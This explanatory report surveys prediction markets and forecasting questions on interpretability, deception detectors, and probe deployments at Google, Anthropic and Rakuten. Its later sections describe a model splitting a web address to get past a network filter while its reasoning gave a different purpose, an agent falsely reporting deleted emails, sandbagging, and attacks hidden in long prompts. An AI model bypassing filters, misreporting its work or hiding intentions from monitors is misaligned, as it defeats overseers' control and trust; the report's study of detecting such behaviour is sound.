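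Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse models, created a market on whether there would be a fully understandable model by 2028. The market's page has not been found, so its price and exact criteria are unknown, but part of a forum discussion about it survives.

One participant asked whether the market would resolve yes if a hostile AI took over, became superintelligent and solved interpretability for itself, perhaps sharing the answer with some captive humans. The participant's more practical concern was that nearly every plausible route to a yes relied heavily on help from AI.

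Gao had not considered an AI takeover because he thought an AI capable of one was extremely unlikely by 2028. He was happy to resolve the market to yes if AI assistants did much of the work. If AI killed everyone first, he would choose N/A or perhaps no. He also leaned towards N/A if people solved alignment without interpretability and only understood models afterwards.

Heavy use of AI raises the question of who has to understand the model. According to the replies at the top of Yudkowsky's thread, the program that makes a discovery can be opaque as long as people can understand the result. That standard works for a single pattern but is harder to apply to a whole model, because an AI might be able to explain any part on request even though no person could follow how all the parts fit together.

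Gao said he cared about the market because it showed whether people believed this was a good direction for research. Another participant thought it was a bad test of that belief. They doubted anyone would fully understand a model by 2028, but expected the attempt to produce useful ideas. For instance, sparse autoencoders rest on assumptions about how models organise their activations, and rigorous work on small systems could show whether those assumptions are right. Gao replied that a market needs a "bright red line" and suggested creating a different one. The participant answered that they did not care about prediction markets, but worried that people often treat the difficulty of full understanding as a reason not to try.

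I think the participant was right about what the price can show. With the market at 5%, the research could still be a good investment if more of it would raise the chance of success to 8%, or if it produced useful tools along the way. At the same price, it could also be a waste of effort, if the 5% came entirely from the chance that future AI systems would solve the problem without using any of today's work.

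### What "fully understand" would mean

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that researchers can still measure progress and suggests two kinds of test.

One test is for explanations of features. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. Another test is for circuits. Researchers state which parts of the model matter for a behaviour, then replace activations that should make no difference if they are right. If performance falls, their account is incomplete.

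Tests like these could give a market the clear criterion that Gao wanted. For instance, a market could resolve yes if an explanation of every feature in a named model preserved 99% of the model's performance. But he also writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of. A market based on one of those tests would probably stay near 0% for years, even while researchers made progress on weaker ones.

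A commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable under any strict definition, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. Giving someone plenty of time to answer each question about the model would not help, because they would still need to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. A looser goal, such as answers more reliable than those from other methods, might be achievable, but the commenter saw little reason to keep calling that "ambitious" interpretability.

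People in the field disagree widely about the prospects for interpretability. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho predicts that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Ho founded Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, so he has a commercial interest in optimism. Nanda has come to think that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Gao says full understanding may be impossible, but considers the possible benefit large enough to justify trying.

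### A percentage market that can only resolve yes

The criteria for Kendiukhov's Manifold market, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, do not allow a partial resolution, although the title suggests that the market measures partial progress. The market stays open until researchers broadly agree that they have solved GPT-2 and then resolves yes, so it can never resolve no. Manifold lists a closing date in 2055, but the criteria do not specify what would happen then.

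A commenter pointed out the mismatch around December 2024 and recommended at least changing the title, and preferably cancelling the market and restarting it with a different structure. Neither had happened by April 2026. The market's probability was 36% in an April 2025 copy of Manifold's page and 33% a year later, after two more people had joined and traded about M100 in total.

The 33% is hard to interpret. Under the criteria, a YES share pays M1 on an unknown future date, and a NO share never pays. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that researchers will solve GPT-2 in 20 years' time, and values M1 today the same as M1.05 in a year. To that trader, a YES share is worth 0.9 ÷ 1.05²⁰, or about M0.34. So a price near 33% is compatible with 90% confidence that researchers will eventually succeed. The price also doesn't measure how much of the model researchers understand, though the title alone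 might suggest that it does.

The criteria also set two different standards for calling GPT-2 solved. The opening paragraph requires researchers to sufficiently understand "the majority" of its internal computations, while the list of conditions requires them to understand its operations fully. As with the poll on superposition, the outcome depends on what a community believes, but here there would be no vote, so Kendiukhov would have to find signs of consensus in conference papers, forums and benchmark studies.

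Even the choice of model is unclear. The criteria specify the "standard" GPT-2 from 2019, but OpenAI released four sizes that year, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All four are far larger than some models that nobody had interpreted as of January 2026, when the forum post *AlgZoo* described examples with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

A true percentage would need an agreed way to count. In 2022, researchers traced the circuit that the smallest GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The circuit includes more than two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, or about one in six. This doesn't mean that one-sixth of the model is understood, because those heads may also do other jobs and the researchers did not try to explain the layers between them.

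Manifold's market on 200 open problems avoided this difficulty by using a public list. When the market opened in July 2023, the list showed existing work on 12 problems, or 6%. The final 14% corresponds to 28 problems. The market's title refers to the percentage of problems "solved", but its criteria counted any problem for which the list showed some work.

### Ten parts that do recognisable jobs

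The user vluzko set more concrete criteria in the Manifold market on whether people will be able to identify distinct submodules by 2028. Researchers would have to find at least ten submodules that each carry out an understandable task, such as addition, or find one and prove that there are no others.

Researchers would also have to show that the model uses each part. If they thought they had found a sorting routine, for example, they could change it to sort in reverse and check that the model then returned data in reverse order when asked to sort it. This is a much better test than a consensus because other researchers could repeat the experiment.

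The model must be at least as capable as "OPT-3 66B", presumably Meta's OPT-66B, released in 2022. That rules out discoveries in tiny models, and probably in OpenAI's sparse Python models, even though their circuits are unusually clean.

Larger models are capable enough, but their parts are harder to separate. The trader jonsimon expected many connections to contribute a little to each task. Without these connections, the network would fail at the task, but including them all would mean including most of the network. Vluzko replied that the market would then most likely resolve no, depending on how tangled the parts were.

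The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good test case. It performs an understandable task in a capable model, and the researchers intervened in the model to check their account. But they found it through learned features, not by isolating a group of neurons. Another trader had asked whether a submodule would count if it was visible only through something like a sparse autoencoder, and whether a part that did simple date arithmetic would be complex enough. Vluzko doesn't seem to have answered either question.

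Vluzko reserved the right to refine the criteria "up until 2026", so that period has ended or is about to. Vluzko also promised to resolve the market N/A if the question turns out to be badly posed, although only moderators and staff can now do that on Manifold. If learned features count as parts, researchers may already have found several of the ten. Otherwise, the methods that work best on large models may be unable to lead to a YES resolution, however well they explain what those models do.

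## What counts as detecting deception from a model's internals?

Vluzko, who created the market on submodules, also created a more practical one on whether interpretability tools for detecting deception will exist by 2027. An unsigned set of forecasting questions from February 2026 includes a much stricter version, with a numerical threshold and detailed definitions. The two questions measure success differently enough that a detector could satisfy either one and fail the other.

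### A market that leaves "deceptive" undefined

In the Manifold market's description, vluzko admits to having no clear definition of "deceptive" and calls this "part of the challenge". The market resolves yes only if someone publishes a good definition and someone builds tools that detect what it describes. Vluzko promises to be lax about the definition, accepting one that captures "even 40%" of what people usually mean by the word.

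Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, asked about two borderline cases. In one, a model gives written reasoning as the full explanation of its answer, but a different prompt produces different reasoning and a different answer. In the other, a model trained on one objective and then on another denies pursuing the first but still scores suspiciously well on it. Vluzko didn't rule on either case, replying that traders were not supposed to use examples to extract a fuzzy concept from the creator.

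The creator of Manifold's *Will deceptive misalignment occur in any AI system before 2030?* did list examples, and one is close to Pfau's second case. A system trained to pursue goal A and then fine-tuned to pursue goal B does not count if developers find that it still pursues A in some situations, but a system that plans deception in its written reasoning does count.

Another user, Noa Nabeshima, refused to trade on vluzko's market until the criteria were clearer. Vluzko asked for suggestions, but none appears in the thread. Pfau later guessed that 66% of AI questions on Manifold and 33% of those on Metaculus were ambiguous enough to shift his forecast by more than 10%.

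The most useful clarification came after Lauro Langosco pointed out that it is easy to detect deception unreliably. Vluzko also thought "reliable" was too fuzzy, and could not set a numerical target without knowing which benchmarks people would use. As an example, though, vluzko said that a tool with close to zero false positives would resolve the question yes if it caught 30% of deceptions, and no if it caught 1%. The example doesn't settle how the question would resolve for a tool that caught between 1% and 30%, or how close to zero the false positive rate must be.

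The requirement for a definition seems easy to meet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. With such a definition, the result should depend on the tools.

A stored copy of the market shows 17 traders, M1,484 in trades and a probability of 48%. The copy carries two dates, 13 April and 15 December 2025, but the probability is probably older than both because the copy still advertises sweepcash. The closing date appears only as "2027", so the market could have less than four weeks left or more than a year.

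### A strict question from an unknown author

The stricter version comes from a document that opens with the question *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?* Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The document has at least 36 questions, on subjects including Chinese models' exam scores and the electricity used in training. No author, sponsor or forecasting platform has been identified. The document is stored on Google's cloud service, which any customer can use, so its address does not show that Google wrote it.

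There are no known forecasts on the question either, and no one is known to have agreed to resolve it. The question is therefore a useful example of detailed wording, but not evidence of what forecasters believe.

For a yes, all of the following would have to happen between 11 February 2026 and 1 July 2027:

- **Source:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI or xAI reports the result in an official publication.
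- **Method:** the technique uses the model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs.
- **Model:** the researchers test a flagship model or one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- **Target:** the technique detects a model pursuing a hidden goal while pretending to comply, and this behaviour "emerged" from training.
- **Score:** the detector reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95, or 95% accuracy on balanced data, in deception scenarios absent from its training data.

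The author describes 0.95 as far above the state of the art and mentions a best score of 0.88 from Anthropic's research on lie detection. That score is a poor guide to interpretability because Anthropic's best results came from prompting and fine-tuning, not from the methods it tested that use a model's internals.

### What an AUROC of 0.95 means

A detector scores each response and flags those above a threshold that its users choose. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest responses. The ROC curve plots the share of deceptive responses caught against the share of honest responses flagged (the false-positive rate) at every possible threshold. AUROC, the area under this curve, is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. It is the same measure as the AUC in the tests of SAE probes.

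AUROC summarises every threshold at once, but a working detector uses only one. To see the difference, suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deceptive scores follow one of the same width with mean *d*. Then:

- AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. An AUROC of 0.95 requires *d* ≈ 2.33.
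- At threshold *t*, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(*t*), and the share of deceptions caught is Φ(*d* − *t*).

A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 2.33, which is also the average deceptive score. The detector therefore catches only half of all deceptions. Stricter limits on false positives reduce that share further.

| False-positive rate | Deceptions caught | Vluzko's ruling, if this rate is "close to 0" |
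|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 22% | Unclear |
| 0.01% | 8% | Unclear |
| 0.0001% | 0.8% | No |

The choice of false-positive rate matters because deception may be rare. Suppose a company checks a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 50 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, it catches about 22 and raises about 1,000. A company with a small review team might need an even lower rate, and a detector that met the strict question's threshold could fail vluzko's test at that rate.

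Conversely, suppose a detector recognises one kind of lie perfectly, never flags an honest response, and scores everything else at random. If that kind makes up 30% of all deceptions, the detector matches vluzko's example of a yes, but its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, far below 0.95.

The strict question's two thresholds aren't equivalent either. Under the same normal distributions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can reach at most 88% accuracy on balanced data. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99 to reach 95% accuracy.

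### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent deception probes have scored anywhere from almost perfect to worse than chance. The table includes two results cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one of them from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The others come from Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), *Telling FIBS* (2026) and Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *AgentDecept* (2026).

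| Source | What the probe had to detect | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | Deceptive responses from a small model | 0.999 | – |
| Apollo Research, cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Strategic deception in new scenarios | 0.96–0.999 | – |
| *Telling FIBS* | A model's falsehoods about itself | 0.98 or more, except on the smallest model | – |
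| Zhang and colleagues | False claims in an AI agent's reports | 0.979 | 19% |
| *Telling FIBS* | False denials of a hidden goal | About 0.91 (median of eight models) | – |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception in unfamiliar scenarios | 0.57–0.72 | 2–8% |
| Another team, cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Deception outside the probe's training domain, after reinforcement learning | 0.376 (mean of four models) | – |

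An AUROC of 0.376 means that the probe usually gave honest examples higher scores than deceptive ones.

The result from Zhang and colleagues shows that the normal model can be badly wrong. From the probe's AUROC of 0.979, the model predicts that the probe will catch about 71% of deceptions at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe actually caught 7 of 37 runs (19%) at that rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

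Even these figures overstate the detector's performance, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate for each turn of an agent's work, and the agents averaged 16 turns per run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. Vluzko would have to decide whether "close to 0" applies to turns or to whole runs.

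None of the high scores would settle the strict question. Apollo's result came too early and from an organisation that isn't on the list. Zhang and colleagues work at a university and at eBay, and their probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model, as it processed transcripts that Gemini had written.

One low score may not be a failure of the probe. *Telling FIBS* tested models that researchers had trained to have hidden goals, and the probe scored only 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. The paper presents evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denials weren't lies. When the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, the score rose to 0.93.

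### Could any test data satisfy the strict question?

To measure AUROC, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception.

One problem is distinguishing strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. To find out which, an experimenter could check whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A similar test for a language model would change what the model believes about its situation and check whether its behaviour changes as a deceiver's would.

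Role-play is another problem. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied but also described its own "ramrod straight" posture, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. A detector that treated "I am Qwen" as honest might therefore be right.

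*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives a deeper reason for these difficulties. Calling a system's behavior strategic deception means attributing beliefs and desires to the system. Interpretability research has mostly described algorithms, and finding an algorithm doesn't settle which beliefs to attribute.

The strict question also requires deception to be emergent, which rules out much of the available data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) still relies on scenarios from Apollo's 2025 study, including role-play and insider trading, which typically give the model a character or situation that encourages it to lie. It is harder to say whether models deliberately trained to deceive qualify. The criteria contrast behaviour that arises from training with behaviour that a prompt explicitly requests, so a lenient judge could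 accept these models. But the author's notes distinguish artificially induced deception from natural deception and suggest that only the latter should count.

The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied look more natural, since nobody told them to lie. One ran out of database queries before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all. But the researchers chose to label reports as misleading without judging intent, and an agent can falsely claim success without a hidden goal.

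The document's opening question suggests that the right examples may be scarce. It resolves yes only if a lab or recognised auditor confirms a case of unprompted sandbagging by the end of 2027. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found none in more than 2,700 test transcripts, according to the question's background. Sandbagging is only one kind of scheming, but the author treats one confirmed case as uncertain while expecting a whole test set of emergent deception six months earlier.

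A lab's best way to get the question resolved as yes may be to test its probe on cases in which a model writes out its plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such written plans sound for current models. But the test would contain only deception that the model had put into words, which a monitor that reads text could also catch. It would not show that the probe works when the model doesn't write out its plan.

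The criteria also set no minimum number of test examples. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.90, its scores follow the normal model, and a lab tests it on many honest examples but only ten deceptive ones. The detector would score 0.95 or higher by luck about one time in seven. But if nobody can assemble a convincing test set, the question resolves no by default, however good the detectors are.

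### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a broader goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He wants it to detect problems including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that users can exploit to bypass safeguards.

The goal doesn't define "reliably" or "most" numerically. If Anthropic could detect nine out of ten kinds of problem, but not deception, Amodei could reasonably call the goal met even though both forecasting questions would resolve no. Conversely, a probe could score 0.95 on emergent deception while most other problems went undetected.

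Neel Nanda was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, partly because current methods are noisy and a model might learn to hide its intentions from them. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic defines misalignment by what a reasonable person with full understanding would object to. It adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools "that may not currently exist".

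Amodei's own forecast is later than the 2027 target. In the same essay, he hopes for a technology like an MRI scan that can diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

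## Has interpretability entered deployed systems, and would the questions have registered it?

Companies have used interpretability in deployed systems, mostly as probes that screen user messages. Google and Anthropic use probes to catch requests for dangerous help, and the Japanese company Rakuten uses them to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Anthropic also examines its models' internals before release. Almost none of this would have changed how a question on Metaculus or Manifold resolved.

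### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini, which the model computes anyway, so screening a request costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge it. Three of the paper's authors, Joshua Engels, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had worked on the 2025 experiments in which ordinary probes performed comparably to SAE probes. Google put a more elaborate version of those ordinary probes into its product.

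The main obstacle was long prompts. A simple probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose an attacker's request takes up 100 tokens that score +9 each, while all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is +4, and the probe flags it. If the attacker hides the same request in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

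In tests on prompts of roughly that length, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks. The researchers' preferred design takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, still +9 in this example. That design missed 3% of attacks, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive.

This probe mistakenly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, missed 21% of those attacks. Using a probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Gemini produced fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

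All these figures come from tests. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed a successful deployment in user-facing versions of Gemini, and they thank a Google team for adding probes to production. Because they are Google's own researchers, this is firm evidence that the company uses such probes. But in the main text they don't give a product name, start date or results from live traffic, or specify which of the tested designs Google chose.

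### Anthropic's two-stage safeguard

Anthropic's route to deployment is easier to follow. In 2025, the company published tests of low-compute safety classifiers that reuse a model's activations, and cautioned that people should try to break such a system before trusting its scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then described a full system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

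In that system, a probe monitors activations from all layers of Claude as it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times that model's score.

The first stage takes almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

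In a month of testing on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05%. Because the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags, Anthropic can tolerate an oversensitive probe.

This month is less clear as evidence of live use. Cunningham and colleagues call it a "shadow deployment", which usually means running a system on real traffic without letting it act, but they also write that the system is used to guard Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary, calls the month "deployment" and presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Someone resolving a forecasting question would probably have recorded live use in January if they relied on the summary, but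 could reasonably have waited if they relied on the paper.

The wait would have ended in June with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic, a probe on Fable 5's activations screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second model. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, handles any request the system blocks.

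This is the firmest confirmation of the three, because Anthropic describes how a named public product works. In one test reported in the card, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Flagging took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Every attempt was an attack, so the test measures misses but not false alarms.

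The available evidence on false alarms covers all of Fable 5's safeguards together, so the probe's share is unknown. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of trials on a command-line coding test, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the unguarded Mythos 5 scored 88%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the rate at roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries.

Other companies may have similar systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a first stage that takes little compute, followed by a second that takes more, but they describe the first stage as a topic classifier and do not mention activations. The search for this account did not cover products from OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft.

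### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before its AI agents sent the messages to other companies' models. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a research post from October 2025, describes the filter built to do this. Several Rakuten employees co-wrote the post, so both Goodfire and Rakuten confirm that the filter went live.

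Goodfire ran messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available model that works alongside the main agent. The team passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, and a classifier used the resulting features to label each token as personal data or not. The team couldn't train on customers' real details for privacy reasons, so it trained the classifier on invented messages and tested it on real ones.

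The SAE probes handled this change better than ordinary probes did, unlike in most earlier comparisons. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the Japanese text and the size of the gap between invented and real messages. The result may not hold generally, even for this task. Notes for a podcast with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, list personal data among the things that SAE features sometimes detect less well than raw activations do.

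The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger language models that performed about as well. But Goodfire also tested a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which found as many items as the SAE probe when the test required exact boundaries, and more when a partial match was enough. Goodfire concedes that some companies should prefer fine-tuning, but claims that probes let a company add new detectors cheaply without disturbing the old ones.

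Goodfire's customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, describes the filter as protecting information across 44 million users, but that is the number of people who use Rakuten in Japan each month. The number who send messages to its agents could be much smaller. The probe also works on a model that never answers the customer, so it meets a broad definition of interpretability in a deployed system but reveals nothing about why Rakuten's agent behaves as it does.

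### Examining models before release

Anthropic's audits come closer to the original aim of understanding a model's behaviour, but they take place before the model reaches users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a section on monitoring internal activations during training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, including probes for dishonesty, emotions and awareness of being tested. Claude sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

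The researchers then looked more closely with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In one case, Mythos 5 was not allowed to access the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. It then split a web address into fragments to get past the filter. Its written reasoning described this as a check on whether the network was reachable, but the tool's description of its activations referred to a trick for bypassing the filter.

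Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be invented and does not treat them as reliable accounts of what a model is thinking. The probes can be hard to interpret too. One trained to detect boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had found the finished solution to a coding task and copied from it. This was useful to find, but it is little evidence that the probe measures boredom.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the audits' monitoring revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the probe scores. A model trained to lower its scores might learn to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it.

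### Steering in public, and perhaps in a product

Steering reached the public earlier than probes did, but only as a demonstration. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet and let people talk to the modified model for about a day. "Golden Gate Claude" brought the bridge into almost every conversation. Later that year, Anthropic tried steering the same model to reduce social bias. Moderate steering could shift answers without much loss of ability, but it also had side effects. For example, steering a feature related to gender bias also changed answers about age.

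In June 2026, Anthropic may briefly have used steering in an ordinary product. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card for Fable 5, which described limits on requests for help building competing AI models. The limits would make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors or small trained adjustments to the model, and users would not be told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

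Researchers objected, and by 11 June, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to an Opus model. The revised card confirms that the hidden limits modified the model's capabilities while it ran. It does not specify the method, and one possibility, altering the prompt, would not involve the model's internals. Outsiders learned of the practice only because Anthropic disclosed it, and they still can't tell whether it included steering.

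### No direct question

A brief web search for a forecasting question about interpretability in a deployed system found none, in keeping with the earlier survey of Metaculus and Manifold. If someone had asked when the first such use would occur, these events would support at least four answers:

- **May 2024**, if a public demonstration counts.
- **October 2025**, when Goodfire announced the Rakuten filter, if the internals can belong to a side model.
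- **January 2026**, if Google's statement about Gemini is enough without details.
- **June 2026**, if a company must explain what the method does in a named product.

The closest existing question is about money.

### Noa Nabeshima's revenue market

Noa Nabeshima refused to trade on the deception market because its criteria were unclear, and later created the Manifold market on the largest revenue any one company will earn from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. Nabeshima will resolve it on 1 January 2030 using a best estimate of that revenue in 2022 dollars. If prices rise by 20% between 2022 and 2028, a company would need to earn $12 million in 2028 to reach the $10 million bracket.

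| Largest revenue in 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 4% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 14% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 17% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 34% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 25% |
| $1 billion or more | 5% |

The two most popular brackets together have 59% of the probability. If the probability within each bracket is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about $27 million. Sixteen people had traded a total of only M722. The copy of the page dates from 17 September 2025, before Goodfire announced the Rakuten filter, so the prices can't reflect any of the probe deployments.

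Nabeshima decides whether probes count. The market defines mechanistic interpretability as work on understanding, in fine detail, what a network's computations do. One suggested test is whether someone could use that understanding to erase and rewrite large parts of a model without harming its performance, though Nabeshima accepts that some qualifying work would not pass it.

The probes for Gemini and Claude fit the definition poorly. They distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges by differences in the model's activations, and no one has to know how the model produces those differences. Anthropic does describe its probes as building on its interpretability research, so a generous judge could count them as products of that research. Rakuten's filter fits better because it uses SAE features, which are meant to be understandable. Goodfire writes that its initial investigations found the features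 very interpretable, but the post does not include those results.

Even if probes count, someone has to work out how much revenue they generate. Goodfire's income from Rakuten would be the simplest case, but no revenue figure for Goodfire or any other interpretability company has turned up. The $59 million that Goodfire advertises is investor funding, not revenue.

Revenue from interpretability is harder to estimate for a large AI lab. Anthropic writes that Fable 5's new safeguards let it release the model safely for general use, so some of the model's revenue arguably depends on them. Suppose that in 2028 a lab earns $20 billion from a model it would otherwise have withheld. If Nabeshima credits probes with 1% of that, the lab contributes $200 million to the total. At 0.1%, it contributes $20 million, which is one bracket lower. If probes don't count as mechanistic interpretability, the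 lab's contribution could be zero. The market's terms include cases that are difficult to estimate, so Nabeshima can't avoid this problem by looking only at companies that sell interpretability directly.

Cunningham and colleagues report that adding probes made their two-stage monitoring system about eight times cheaper to run. That saving could be worth a great deal to a lab, but a literal reading of the question's title would exclude it because it isn't revenue.

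### The events against the questions

The table compares the probe deployments and Anthropic's audits with the main questions. "Claude safeguards" means the system for Sonnet 4.5 and its successor for Fable 5.

| Question | Gemini probes | Claude safeguards | Rakuten filter | Anthropic's audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers, 2021 through 2026 | Probably adds one | Probably adds none | Adds none | Adds none |
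| SAEs beat baselines within a year (Nanda) | Not an SAE | Not an SAE | Right method, but too late | Too late |
| Eight of ten SAE accomplishments by May 2025 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| OpenAI releases an interpretable model by end of 2024 | Wrong company | Wrong company | Wrong company | Wrong company |
| A useful pattern unfamiliar in 2006 (Yudkowsky) | No new pattern | No new pattern | No new pattern | No clear candidate |
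| Ten distinct submodules by 2028 | None isolated | None isolated | None isolated | None isolated |
| Tools for detecting deception by 2027 | Detects misuse | Detects misuse | Detects personal data | Right target, but success rate unclear |
| A lab reports a deception AUROC of 0.95 by July 2027 | Too early, wrong target | Right source, method and model; wrong target | Wrong company and target | Right source, method and model; no qualifying score |
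| Largest revenue in 2028 | Possible, if probes count | Possible, if probes count | Possible, most directly | No direct revenue |
| Use with real users (no question found) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The paper count comes closest to registering a deployment, but only by accident. The abstract of the paper on Gemini's probes mentions "AI safety", though only in a remark about automating research. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper about putting probes into production, does not contain "AI safety", "interpretability" or "explainability", so Metaculus would have missed it if it searched abstracts for those terms. Goodfire and Anthropic published the other accounts on their own websites, which an arXiv search doesn't cover. These deployments might therefore add one paper to a total that forecasters expected to reach about 7,000.

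Some of the other misses are due to timing. The markets on OpenAI and on SAE accomplishments had closed by mid-2025, and the probe deployments became public between October 2025 and June 2026. But longer deadlines would not have helped much, because the OpenAI markets covered only that company and the Rakuten filter could have met at most a few of the ten conditions for SAEs.

The choice of method mattered more. Researchers had proposed linear probes by 2016, so when people wrote questions about interpretability in 2023 and 2024, probes were already a familiar baseline for newer methods. Question writers may have found it too dull to ask whether anyone would use them in a product. Probes are simple and take little compute, which made them an obvious baseline and also practical for screening every request to a large service.

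The deception questions missed this adoption for a different reason. To train a probe, a company needs examples it can label with confidence. Google had cybersecurity experts select and label requests for help with attacks, along with harmless requests that look similar. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubted that such examples exist yet for strategic deception. Companies also have an immediate reason to stop customers from misusing a model, whereas labs are still trying to confirm the kind of deception these questions describe.

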